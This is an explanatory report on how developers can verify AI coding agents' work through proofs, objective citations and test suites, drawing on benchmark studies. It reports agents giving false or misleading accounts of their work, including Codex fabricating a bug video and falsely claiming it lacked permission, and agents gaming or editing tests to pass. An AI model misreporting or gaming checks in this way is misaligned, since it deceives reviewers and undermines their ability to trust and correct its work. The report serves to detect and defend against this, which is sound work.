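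*P³* also reports that when the specification set no limit on running time, agents sometimes wrote programs that provably met it but were too slow to be practical. A version of `split_bill` that tried every possible list of shares until one satisfied the three rules would be provably correct, but it might never finish splitting a bill among 20 people.

An agent can also get a program past the checker without proving everything. Dafny has attributes that tell it to accept a statement without proof, skip part of the code or trust code written elsewhere. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on how verified code from language models can fail, cites the Dafny manual's entries on all three.

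Even a complete, valid proof can miss a bug if the property is wrong. The faulty `split_bill` always returns n shares, and they never differ by more than a cent. If the developer forgets to require that the shares add up to the total, an agent can prove that the function meets the specification for every possible bill. The agent can also prove that the function meets the specification if the developer includes all three rules but applies them only to totals that divide evenly. The checker will accept either proof, even though the function splits a $10.00 bill among three people into shares that total only $9.99.

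## How can citations make an agent's claims checkable?

Tests and proofs check what a program does, but an agent's report on its work also contains claims that no test covers. After converting the bill app to cents, an agent might write that no caller (code that uses a function) passes a negative total to `split_bill`, that the payment company's rules require something, or that a particular commit (a saved version of the code with its own ID) introduced a bug.

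*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports that agents had written during real work on public projects. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the figure may differ for private projects. In a separate set of cases where a user had challenged such a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time, although half of the cases took less than six minutes.

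A claim is easier to check if it comes with an objective citation, which is a pointer to evidence that a checker can open and that the agent did not create just to support the claim. A citation to the agent's own notes doesn't qualify. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that one research system's reports sometimes cited notes from another part of the system instead of the original sources.

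### Forms of objective citation

| Form | Example in the bill app |
|---|---|
| File and line at a fixed commit | `refunds.py`, line 27, at commit 4f2a9c1 |
| Clause of a specification | Section 4.2 of the payment company's rules, version 3 |
| Exact quotation | The sentence in that section, word for word |
| Command with its recorded output | A search for `split_bill` and every line it printed |
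| Log from a build system the agent does not control | The test results for commit 4f2a9c1 on the company's build server |

A citation to a line in a file needs to name the commit, because later edits may change what is on that line. A citation to a clause needs a version number for the same reason.

An agent that cites a command's output should include the full command, because its options can hide part of the results. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker called Biome and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, which showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported that everything was clean, but a later run found a formatting error. If the agent had put the command and its output beside the claim, a reader could have noticed that the line showed only that the run had finished.

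### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | Typical time | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pointer resolve? | Under a second | Yes |
| Does the quotation match? | Under a second | Yes |
| Does the source support the claim? | Minutes | Partly |
| Is contrary evidence left out? | Minutes to days | Only if it can search everywhere the evidence might be |

A pointer resolves if the file, line, clause or log it points to exists. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (Arafat, 2025) gives examples of language models citing pointers that didn't resolve when they answered questions about a codebase. One cited a file that didn't exist, and another cited lines 800 to 850 of a file that ended at line 664. Arafat built a system that accepts a citation only if the cited lines overlap with code the system has retrieved for that question. This stopped every invented file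 and line range in the tests, but the lines in an accepted citation may still have nothing to do with the claim.

A program can check a quotation by searching the cited source for the exact words. Suppose an agent misquotes a payment company's rule, writing that refunds "must" go to the card used for the payment when the rule uses the word "should". The search will find no match for the quotation. If the agent quotes the rule correctly but describes it as a requirement, automated checks will pass, and someone has to notice that "should" allows exceptions.

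Evidence can also be genuine but concern something other than what the agent claimed. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix to a branch and reported that it was already in the pull request. The commit was real, but the maintainers had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. In a third case, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" after its fix, but the health check had passed for the previous version. A program can catch this kind of mistake if the claim and the evidence both specify a commit.

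Language models can do some of the remaining checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of what the agent did. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the page had a "Load more" button. The detector flagged this claim, but the model missed it when simply asked. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector.

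### "No caller passes a negative total"

Suppose the agent reports that it left refunds out of its tests because no caller passes a negative total to `split_bill`. If the claim is wrong, diners will get the wrong refunds. On a $10.00 bill, the correct function charges three people 334, 333 and 333 cents. To refund the bill, the app might split −1000 cents. Python rounds the quotient down to −334, leaving a remainder of 2, so the function returns −333, −333 and −334. The refunds total $10.00, but the first diner loses a cent and the third gains one.

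The agent cites three callers at commit 4f2a9c1: the receipt page, the payment reminders and the bill entry page. A program confirms that the lines exist and match the quotations. Each line reads `split_bill(bill.total_cents, n)`, which doesn't show whether the total can be negative, so the agent also cites the line where the app rejects any bill with a negative total. Someone reads all four lines and agrees that these callers are safe.

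But the claim concerns every caller, and one exception makes it false. If the refund code contains `split_bill(-refund_cents, n)`, every citation is accurate and the claim is still wrong. A list of safe callers supports the claim only if the search that produced the list was complete. The agent should therefore cite the search as well:

```
git grep -n "split_bill" 4f2a9c1
```

This command searches the project's text files at that commit and prints every line that contains the function's name. A checker can run it again in a second and compare the output with the agent's list. If the output includes a line from `refunds.py` that the agent left out, the checker has found the contrary evidence.

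Even this search can miss callers. If a file imports the function under another name, the search finds the import but not the calls. Code that builds the name at runtime, for example from "split_" and another word, may not contain the full name anywhere. The phone app may be in a separate project and reach the function through the server. The agent's evidence therefore supports only a narrower claim, such as "no line in this project that calls `split_bill` by name passes a negative total".

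The developer can also rely less on the claim by making the function stop with an error when the total is negative. Then, if the refund code does call the function, refunds will fail visibly instead of moving a cent from one diner to another.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, counting only claims that need a citation:

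precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations

recall = fully supported claims ÷ all claims that need support

Suppose the agent's report on the conversion makes five claims:

| Claim | Citations | Citations that give some support | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages now read amounts in cents | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| The payment company refuses charges below 50 cents | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| No caller passes a negative total | 3 | 3 | No, the search was incomplete |
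| All tests pass on the final version | 1 | 0 | No, the log belongs to an earlier commit |
| The rounding bug came in with commit 91bd0e7 | 0 | 0 | No |

Seven of the eight citations give some support, so precision is 87.5%. Only two of the five claims have full support, so recall is 40%. A reader who opened a few citations at random would probably overrate the report.

Definitions of precision vary. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, counts a citation as relevant if a model judges that it supports some of the claim's key points. A stricter rule counts a citation only when its claim has full support, which lowers precision in the example to four out of eight, or 50%.

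An agent can also improve either score without doing better work. It can raise recall by leaving out claims that are hard to support, and raise precision by citing only the most obvious evidence.

### How accurate are agents' citations?

Most recent measurements concern research agents, which search the web and write reports with references. Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 questions and measured citation recall, the share of claims needing support that had enough. The systems scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. On a larger set of 50 questions, the best system had a recall of 64.5% and a precision, the share of its citations that were sound, of 87.6%.

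In the weakest system, the main agent often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. In the best system, only about 31% of the errors were inventions like this, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the sources behind a claim. Telling the main agent not to use information without citations raised recall to 69.6%. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes raised recall to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. Each recall figure is uncertain by three to four points, so chance may explain part of the gain. A language model did the judging, and on a related task its verdicts matched people's 76% of the time.

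In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested citations from 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the specific claim. A checker who confirms only that the links work therefore learns little about whether the claims are true.

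When researchers raised the limit on an agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, allowing it to search more, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method may understate accuracy because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts uncertain cases as failures.

Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), and a citation quality score of 65% for the best system on another benchmark. On *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's research agent averaged 111 supported citations per report but was less accurate than Perplexity's. Because the questions and definitions differ, these figures can't show whether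 agents have improved.

Arafat measured 92% citation accuracy in answers to 180 questions about 30 Python codebases. The models were small, however, and a citation counted as accurate if it pointed to the right code, even if the explanation was wrong.

*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and measured how much relevant code they failed to cite. Each agent received a commit known to have introduced a security hole and had to cite the code needed to show that it did. For 111 such commits, an annotator had marked the relevant code with help from agents that had the answers. The seven models opened 73% to 92% of the relevant lines but cited only 9% to 36%. GPT-5.5 cited the largest share. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision, since 70% of what it cited was relevant, but it cited only 14% of the relevant code.

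The agents were best at citing the faulty lines and worst at citing the definitions or settings elsewhere that those lines depended on. A reader can then see which lines the agent blames but has to work out why they are dangerous. The missing code helps, since GPT-5.5 identified the security hole 27% of the time when it saw only the edits and 75% of the time when it also saw the marked code.

Agents also make false claims about their own citations. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, Qwen3.6 built a web-research agent and reported that all its citations resolved, even though feedback on its two test cases one round earlier had shown no matching citations.

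In 2022, DeepMind trained GopherCite to support its answers with exact quotations, but warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search engines and found that about three-quarters of the citations supported their sentence (precision) and about half of the sentences were fully supported (recall). Gao and colleagues automated these measurements the same year in a benchmark called ALCE. Hirsch and colleagues cite ALCE for the standard definition of recall.

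### A convincing video of a bug

The faked recording mentioned earlier shows how evidence can look excellent and be worthless. Luu wanted to know which commit had introduced a bug in how a page responded to the user. The code had no tests, and the usual tool for finding a faulty commit, which tries versions between a good one and a bad one, wouldn't work. Luu gave Codex a range of dates and asked it to find the commit.

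Codex first named a commit from after that period, which couldn't be right, and then one or two others that were also obviously wrong. The next commit it named was plausible. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove its theory, Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the result.

Luu then asked for a video of the whole application running in the normal browser test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered to record the steps in Playwright, a tool that operates a browser from code. The video seemed to confirm the theory, but it felt wrong to Luu, who tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had recorded an artificial environment designed to make the bug appear.

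The video would have passed the first three checks, because the file opened and its contents supported the claim. The flaw was in how Codex had made it. A reviewer could have found the flaw by reading the code that produced the video or by running both versions in the normal environment. Codex's refusal to use that environment was a reason to look more closely.

Luu still considers a recording necessary when a person will review a bug that should be visible on screen. In Luu's experience, requiring one reduces false alarms somewhat, and having one agent review the video and another the code behind it reduces them further.

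### Composed and recorded evidence

An agent composes evidence when it decides what the evidence contains, such as when it summarizes a test run, types output into a report, or takes a screenshot of a page it built for that purpose. A system records evidence independently when the agent can't change what is recorded, even if the agent started the recording. Examples include a build server's log, if the agent can't edit the server's files, and the record of when a pull request merged.

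*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends confirming an agent's claim in the system that holds the authoritative record. For the bill app, this means checking the shares in the database, the charges in the payment company's records, and whether the fix is in the official version on the code-hosting site. An agent can make a false claim without trying to deceive. It writes its progress messages from the material in its context, which may include old checklists and summaries of earlier attempts, so it can report a task as done based on those notes when the task is unfinished.

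Independent records must also match the claim. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A record can also be authentic but uninformative. If the agent's change removes the test for odd cents from the list that the build server runs, the log will correctly show that every remaining test passed. The checker should therefore look for changes to the tests or build settings.

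Some claims have no recorded evidence to cite. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) reports that agents don't measure most of the speed improvements they claim in pull requests, and suggests asking them to attach an operating system trace. If an agent claims that the receipt page is faster because it reads from the disk less often, a trace can show whether the number of reads fell.

### Willison's rule and Showboat

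In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) argues that whoever submits a change should supply evidence that it works, instead of leaving reviewers to find out. First, the developer has to see the code do the right thing. Willison likes to paste the commands he ran and their output into the code review, or attach a screen recording if commands can't show the result. Second, the change must include an automated test that fails if someone removes the new code. He wants coding agents to follow the same steps, but a person remains accountable for the result.

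Willison built Showboat, a small program that helps agents supply such evidence, and describes it in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (2026). The agent uses it to assemble a document from written notes, images, and commands with their output. Showboat itself runs each command and copies the output into the document. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison explains that this discourages an agent from writing down what it hoped had happened.

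For the conversion to cents, the document might contain a note about odd cents, the command that splits a $10.01 bill, its output (334, 334, 333) and a screenshot of the receipt page. The agent writes the note itself, but the output comes from a real run as long as the agent uses Showboat as intended.

A Showboat document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly, which can leave output in it that no command produced. Showboat can rerun all the commands and report any differences, though Willison isn't fully convinced by the design of that feature. Rerunning the commands would expose invented output, but it would also flag harmless differences, such as a new date. If the agent built a misleading environment, rerunning the commands there would reproduce the misleading result.

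*Two new Showboat tools* (Willison, 2026) describes how Showboat can also send each part of the document to a separate server as the agent adds it. If the agent can't alter the server's copy, comparing it with the local file will reveal any later edits to that file. The agent could still send false output, so it would be more secure for the server to run the commands.

Willison has since added a way for agents to record video demonstrations, described in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*. The tool uses Playwright, as Codex did in Luu's case, so a reviewer needs to know which application the browser opened.

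### Do citations make readers check less?

One objection is that references make a report look trustworthy, so people accept it without opening them. Studies of chatbots support the first part. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer. Participants were randomly shown no citations, one or five. Those who saw citations trusted the answers more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did.

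Some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions. They trusted the answers less than people who saw relevant links, but the researchers report that even random links raised trust compared with none. People checked the links in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address, so even fewer people may have read the source. When people did check, they trusted answers with random links about as much as answers with no links, though this comparison rests on few cases.

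Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, saw similar behaviour when 12 students used nine chatbots. The students were supposed to judge whether the answers were accurate, but they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

The second part of the objection, that citations reduce checking, has less support. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people without citations had nothing to hover over, and the researchers didn't record whether they looked for confirmation elsewhere. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 14 of 21 participants described doing extra work to verify answers, often because they distrusted the sources. These studies concern general questions, and developers responsible for a change may check more carefully than people in an experiment.

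Readers may be more likely to check evidence shown alongside the claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research in which people often ignored links to other sites but engaged more with evidence they could open in place. In a pull request, the cited line of code or command output can appear directly below the claim. A program can also check every pointer and quotation before anyone reads the report, so the reviewer can focus on whether the evidence supports the claim.

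Even occasional checks by a person are useful if the same agent writes many reports. Suppose each report has eight citations, one of which doesn't support its claim, and a reviewer opens one at random. The chance of finding the bad citation in any one report is only 12.5%. Over 20 reports, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (7/8)^20 ≈ 93%

A reviewer who checks citations at random will miss most of the individual errors but will probably learn that the agent's citations need closer checking. A random check isn't enough where a single error would do serious damage. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that decide what the team accepts, merges or deploys. For the bill app, somebody should always check the claim about negative totals before the new refund code goes live.

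## How much does a passing test suite prove?

An agent's change can pass every test and still be wrong. Coding benchmarks give some idea of how often this happens, because they grade thousands of agents' changes with tests written by people, and researchers can then examine the passing changes more closely.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Several results in earlier sections come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. Tests in the second pass both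 before and after the fix, and detect damage to other features. The agent's patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

For a fix to the lost cent in `split_bill`, the first set might contain one test that splits 1000 cents among 3 people, and the second might contain the older test that splits 900 cents. A patch that passes both tests counts as correct, even if it splits other bills wrongly.

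In some ways these tests are better for judging a patch than an everyday test suite. The developers who wrote them knew the right fix, and the agent can't fit its code to tests it can't see. But the developers only needed to check that fix, and didn't have to consider all the ways another patch might be wrong.

### Do maintainers accept the patches that pass?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the others on the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch. For each patch,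 they said whether they would merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

Reviewers don't always agree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to estimate what share of their patches were good enough to merge. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% would become 50%.

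Before this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

| Measure | Average for the five models |
|---|---|
| Patches that passed the hidden tests | About 58% |
| Patches that maintainers would merge | About 23% |
| Patches that maintainers would merge, after adjustment | About 33% |

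Maintainers would therefore merge about 39 of every 100 passing patches, or 58 after the adjustment. In its summary, METR says they would reject roughly half.

Reviewers rejected patches for three main reasons, which match the first three questions about a change at the start of this report: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's standards. Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false acceptances in the ordinary sense, because the code passed the tests but didn't work. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

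Working code can still cause trouble later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would merge a patch. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users see the same message either way, so a test of the current output can't detect the problem. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

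The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The study also covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the maintainers reviewed old issues without the automated checks they normally have. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

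The models are also out of date. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress to close gaps of this size quickly, according to The Decoder. Newer models seem to be improving fast on FrontierCode's set of 100 harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% in June 2026. By September, Anthropic reported 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to CodeSOTA, although on a revised version of the benchmark.

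METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch from scratch. Comparing these verification and construction times would show directly how much work delegation could save, but METR's report includes no figures for either.

### Passing patches on harder tasks

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) does estimate how much work remains after a patch passes. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the property-testing library Hypothesis. On average, the human fixes changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and took maintainers 1.3 hours.

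The agent's patches passed the hidden human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one didn't implement the main function correctly.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, or about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate for patches in general was 42 minutes. Passing patches therefore needed less repair, but still more than a quick look. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, and the figure for passing patches is based on only four cases. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

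### How many wrong patches get through?

Maintainers reject patches for many reasons, so their decisions don't directly measure how often tests accept code that doesn't work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) measured this by strengthening the tests. A model first wrote tests for any code near each fix that the original tests didn't execute. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and tests to reject them.

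In one task, Django had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so twenty-five agent patches passed even though they left out the step that converts other values to text. They failed when a new test supplied a number. The original test had the same weakness as one that checks `split_bill` only on a bill that divides evenly.

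The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 passing patches. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of f, the share of wrong changes that a check accepts. Thirty agents attempting 500 tasks each make 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. Adding the 2,184 patches that failed only the stronger tests gives 6,143 wrong patches. The original tests had accepted

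2,184 ÷ 6,143 ≈ 36%

of them, which is close to the 37.5% at which delegating the conversion to cents stopped saving time.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, an auditor model tried to write a test that the human fix passed and the agent's patch failed. Patches for 58.2% of the tasks survived this audit, which overturned nearly a third of the passing patches. If all the overturned patches were wrong, the hidden tests had accepted about 64% of all the wrong patches.

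Both estimates of f are uncertain. An auditor that compares patches with the human fix may count a harmless difference, such as who pays the odd cent, as an error. Stronger tests can still miss faults, and some patches that failed the original tests may have been correct, so the true share could also be higher.

Ma and colleagues also found that a precise specification helped. When Opus received a correct formal specification, its patches passed the tests on about 95% of tasks, and nearly as many passed when the researchers also required a proof. With a specification in structured prose, 97.8% passed the tests but only 80.0% passed the audit.

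### When the tests are wrong about correct work

Tests can also reject patches that do what the issue asks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. Experienced engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to make a tool read type hints in Python code. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working patch that used another name failed immediately. In another task, the original pull request fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the agent covered only one.

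The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may contain more. METR found less of this problem in a small check. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the tasks during training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for certain tasks. A remembered fix may well be correct, so this weakens a pass as evidence of the model's ability more than as evidence that the patch works.

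OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation in early July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

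The faults were of four kinds, and they don't all distort the result in the same direction:

| Fault | Usual effect | Example in the bill app |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require details that nobody specified | False rejection | The test calls a function named `share_odd_cents`, which the request doesn't mention |
| The description leaves out a requirement | False rejection | The test expects whoever paid the restaurant to cover the odd cent |
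| The tests cover too little of the request | False acceptance | The test splits only bills that divide evenly |
| The description is misleading | False rejection | The request says to round every share up, but the test expects the shares to equal the total |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last kind, where the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

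Human reviewers chose low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the review by agents. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the engineers didn't review the tasks that the filter had cleared. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes the tests leaves no such record, so the filter could have missed some tasks with low-coverage tests.

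By the time of the audit, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. The tests for those tasks may have checked too little, or the model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original fix.

Other audits also found many false rejections. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a person who reviewed the whole benchmark considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous issues or overly narrow tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) relaxed tests in SWE-bench Verified that demanded more than the specification did. Many patches that had failed the original tests passed the relaxed ones.

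Stricter tests can reject more wrong patches but also more correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests before publishing their results and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests depended on the particular way the human fix worked. They revised or removed those tests.

Lu and colleagues check for both errors when they build a task. The task's author first acts as a lazy programmer and tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one and confirms that it passes. Lu and colleagues, who work for Cognition, the seller of the coding agent Devin, report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro. A team could check the tests of `split_bill` in the same way, by confirming that they reject a version that loses the odd cents and accept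 one that charges those cents to different people than the official version does.

### Keeping the tests independent of the agent

Agents sometimes satisfy tests without doing the task. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones.

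One defence is to grade the change with tests that the agent can't edit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that uses the project's own tests, even if the agent has changed its copy. FrontierCode adds its test files only when grading begins, and can limit which files a patch may change. In the bill app, the build server could take the test files from the official version instead of the agent's branch. The agent could still add tests, but editing an existing one wouldn't change the result.

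This also blocks some legitimate edits. When the app switches from dollars to cents, the old test for the code that saves shares still supplies dollar amounts, so a correct change fails that test. Someone has to approve a new version of the test before the build server uses it.

A second defence is to hold some tests back, as in the earlier example of the $10.03 bill. The hidden tests can combine features that the visible tests check separately, without adding any requirements. *SpecBench* does this for 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. For the bill app, visible tests might cover splitting a bill, removing a diner and issuing a refund, and a hidden test would do all three in a row.

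Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests as a measure of gaming, but an honest agent can also produce a gap by failing to make the features work together. The cause matters little when deciding whether to accept a change. The gap tended to be wider on larger tasks. It was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines but reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap. Hidden tests are therefore most useful for large changes, which are also the hardest to review by reading.

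Hidden tests need to be inaccessible to the agent. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project history from after the issue, because it contains the human fix. A team doing new work has no such fix to hide, but it should keep its hidden tests outside any project the agent can read.

The third defence is an alert when a change touches existing tests. This command lists the test files that a branch has modified, deleted or renamed since it split off from the official version, here called `main`:

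```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=MDR main...HEAD -- tests/
```

The list leaves out new files, which can't weaken an old test by themselves. If the list isn't empty, the build server can ask for a person's approval. The reviewer then has a specific question to answer, such as why the expected shares of a $10.01 bill have changed. The alert shouldn't reject a change automatically, because a legitimate change such as the conversion to cents would also trigger it. A similar alert should cover the settings that determine which tests run.

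### What a pass rules out

If the tests are sound and the agent hasn't interfered with them, a pass rules out particular failures:

| Question | Ruled out | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change do what the developer asked for? | Wrong results in the tested cases | Other inputs, and requirements that no test covers |
| Does it break anything else? | Damage that the existing tests detect | Damage to features without tests |
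| Can other people maintain it? | Very little | Structure, duplication, readability and documentation |
| Are the agent's statements about it true? | A false claim that these tests pass | Every other claim |

How much confidence a pass should give also depends on the agent. If p is the chance that a change is right before testing, and correct changes always pass, the chance that a passing change is right is

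p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

For the conversion to cents, p was 0.7. If f is 36%, the estimate from the stronger tests, a pass raises the chance that the change is right to 87%. If f is 64%, the chance rises only to 78%. For an agent with a p of 0.9, the chances would be 96% and 93%. For the week-long change that the agent gets right one time in ten, a pass raises the chance to only 24%, even with f at 36%.

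## Can an agent write the tests for its own work?

People wrote the tests in SWE-bench, but in everyday work the agent that makes a change often writes the tests for it too. A misreading of the request can then end up in both. An agent that thinks leftover cents should disappear might write the faulty `split_bill` and then this test:

```python
def test_split_bill():
    for total, n in [(900, 3), (1000, 3), (1000, 7)]:
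        expected = total // n
        assert split_bill(total, n) == [expected] * n
```

The test misses the fault even though two of its three bills leave a remainder. It calculates the expected share with the same division as the function, so both give 333, 333, 333 for a $10.00 bill. A correct function would fail this test, so an agent that trusts the test may put the fault back after a developer has fixed it.

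An agent that understands the request perfectly can still write poor tests, because it may not think of the situations where the code could fail.

### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code affects the tests it then writes. They had five models solve short programming exercises and kept the incorrect solutions whose faults were hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

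The model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty code was already in the conversation, and about 25% when the model started a new conversation and saw only the task description. Giving a model both the description and the code was hardly better than giving it the code alone, which suggests that models mostly follow the code once they can see it. Asking them to reason step by step or to review their tests afterwards didn't solve the problem.

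Tests written from the description detected more faults than the others, even though they had about the same line coverage and often triggered fewer of the faults. They seem to have done better because their expected results were more often right.

The models were fairly small and the exercises short, so the percentages may not apply to the best current agents. Even the better method missed three in four faults, partly because the researchers had excluded the easy ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports a similar result. When models saw buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on the bug and passed on the fixed version.

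Letting an agent run its tests and revise its work may not solve the problem. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that develops code and tests together, most failed attempts ended with code that passed the agent's tests but failed the project's tests. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong, and it sometimes changes correct code to pass an incorrect test.

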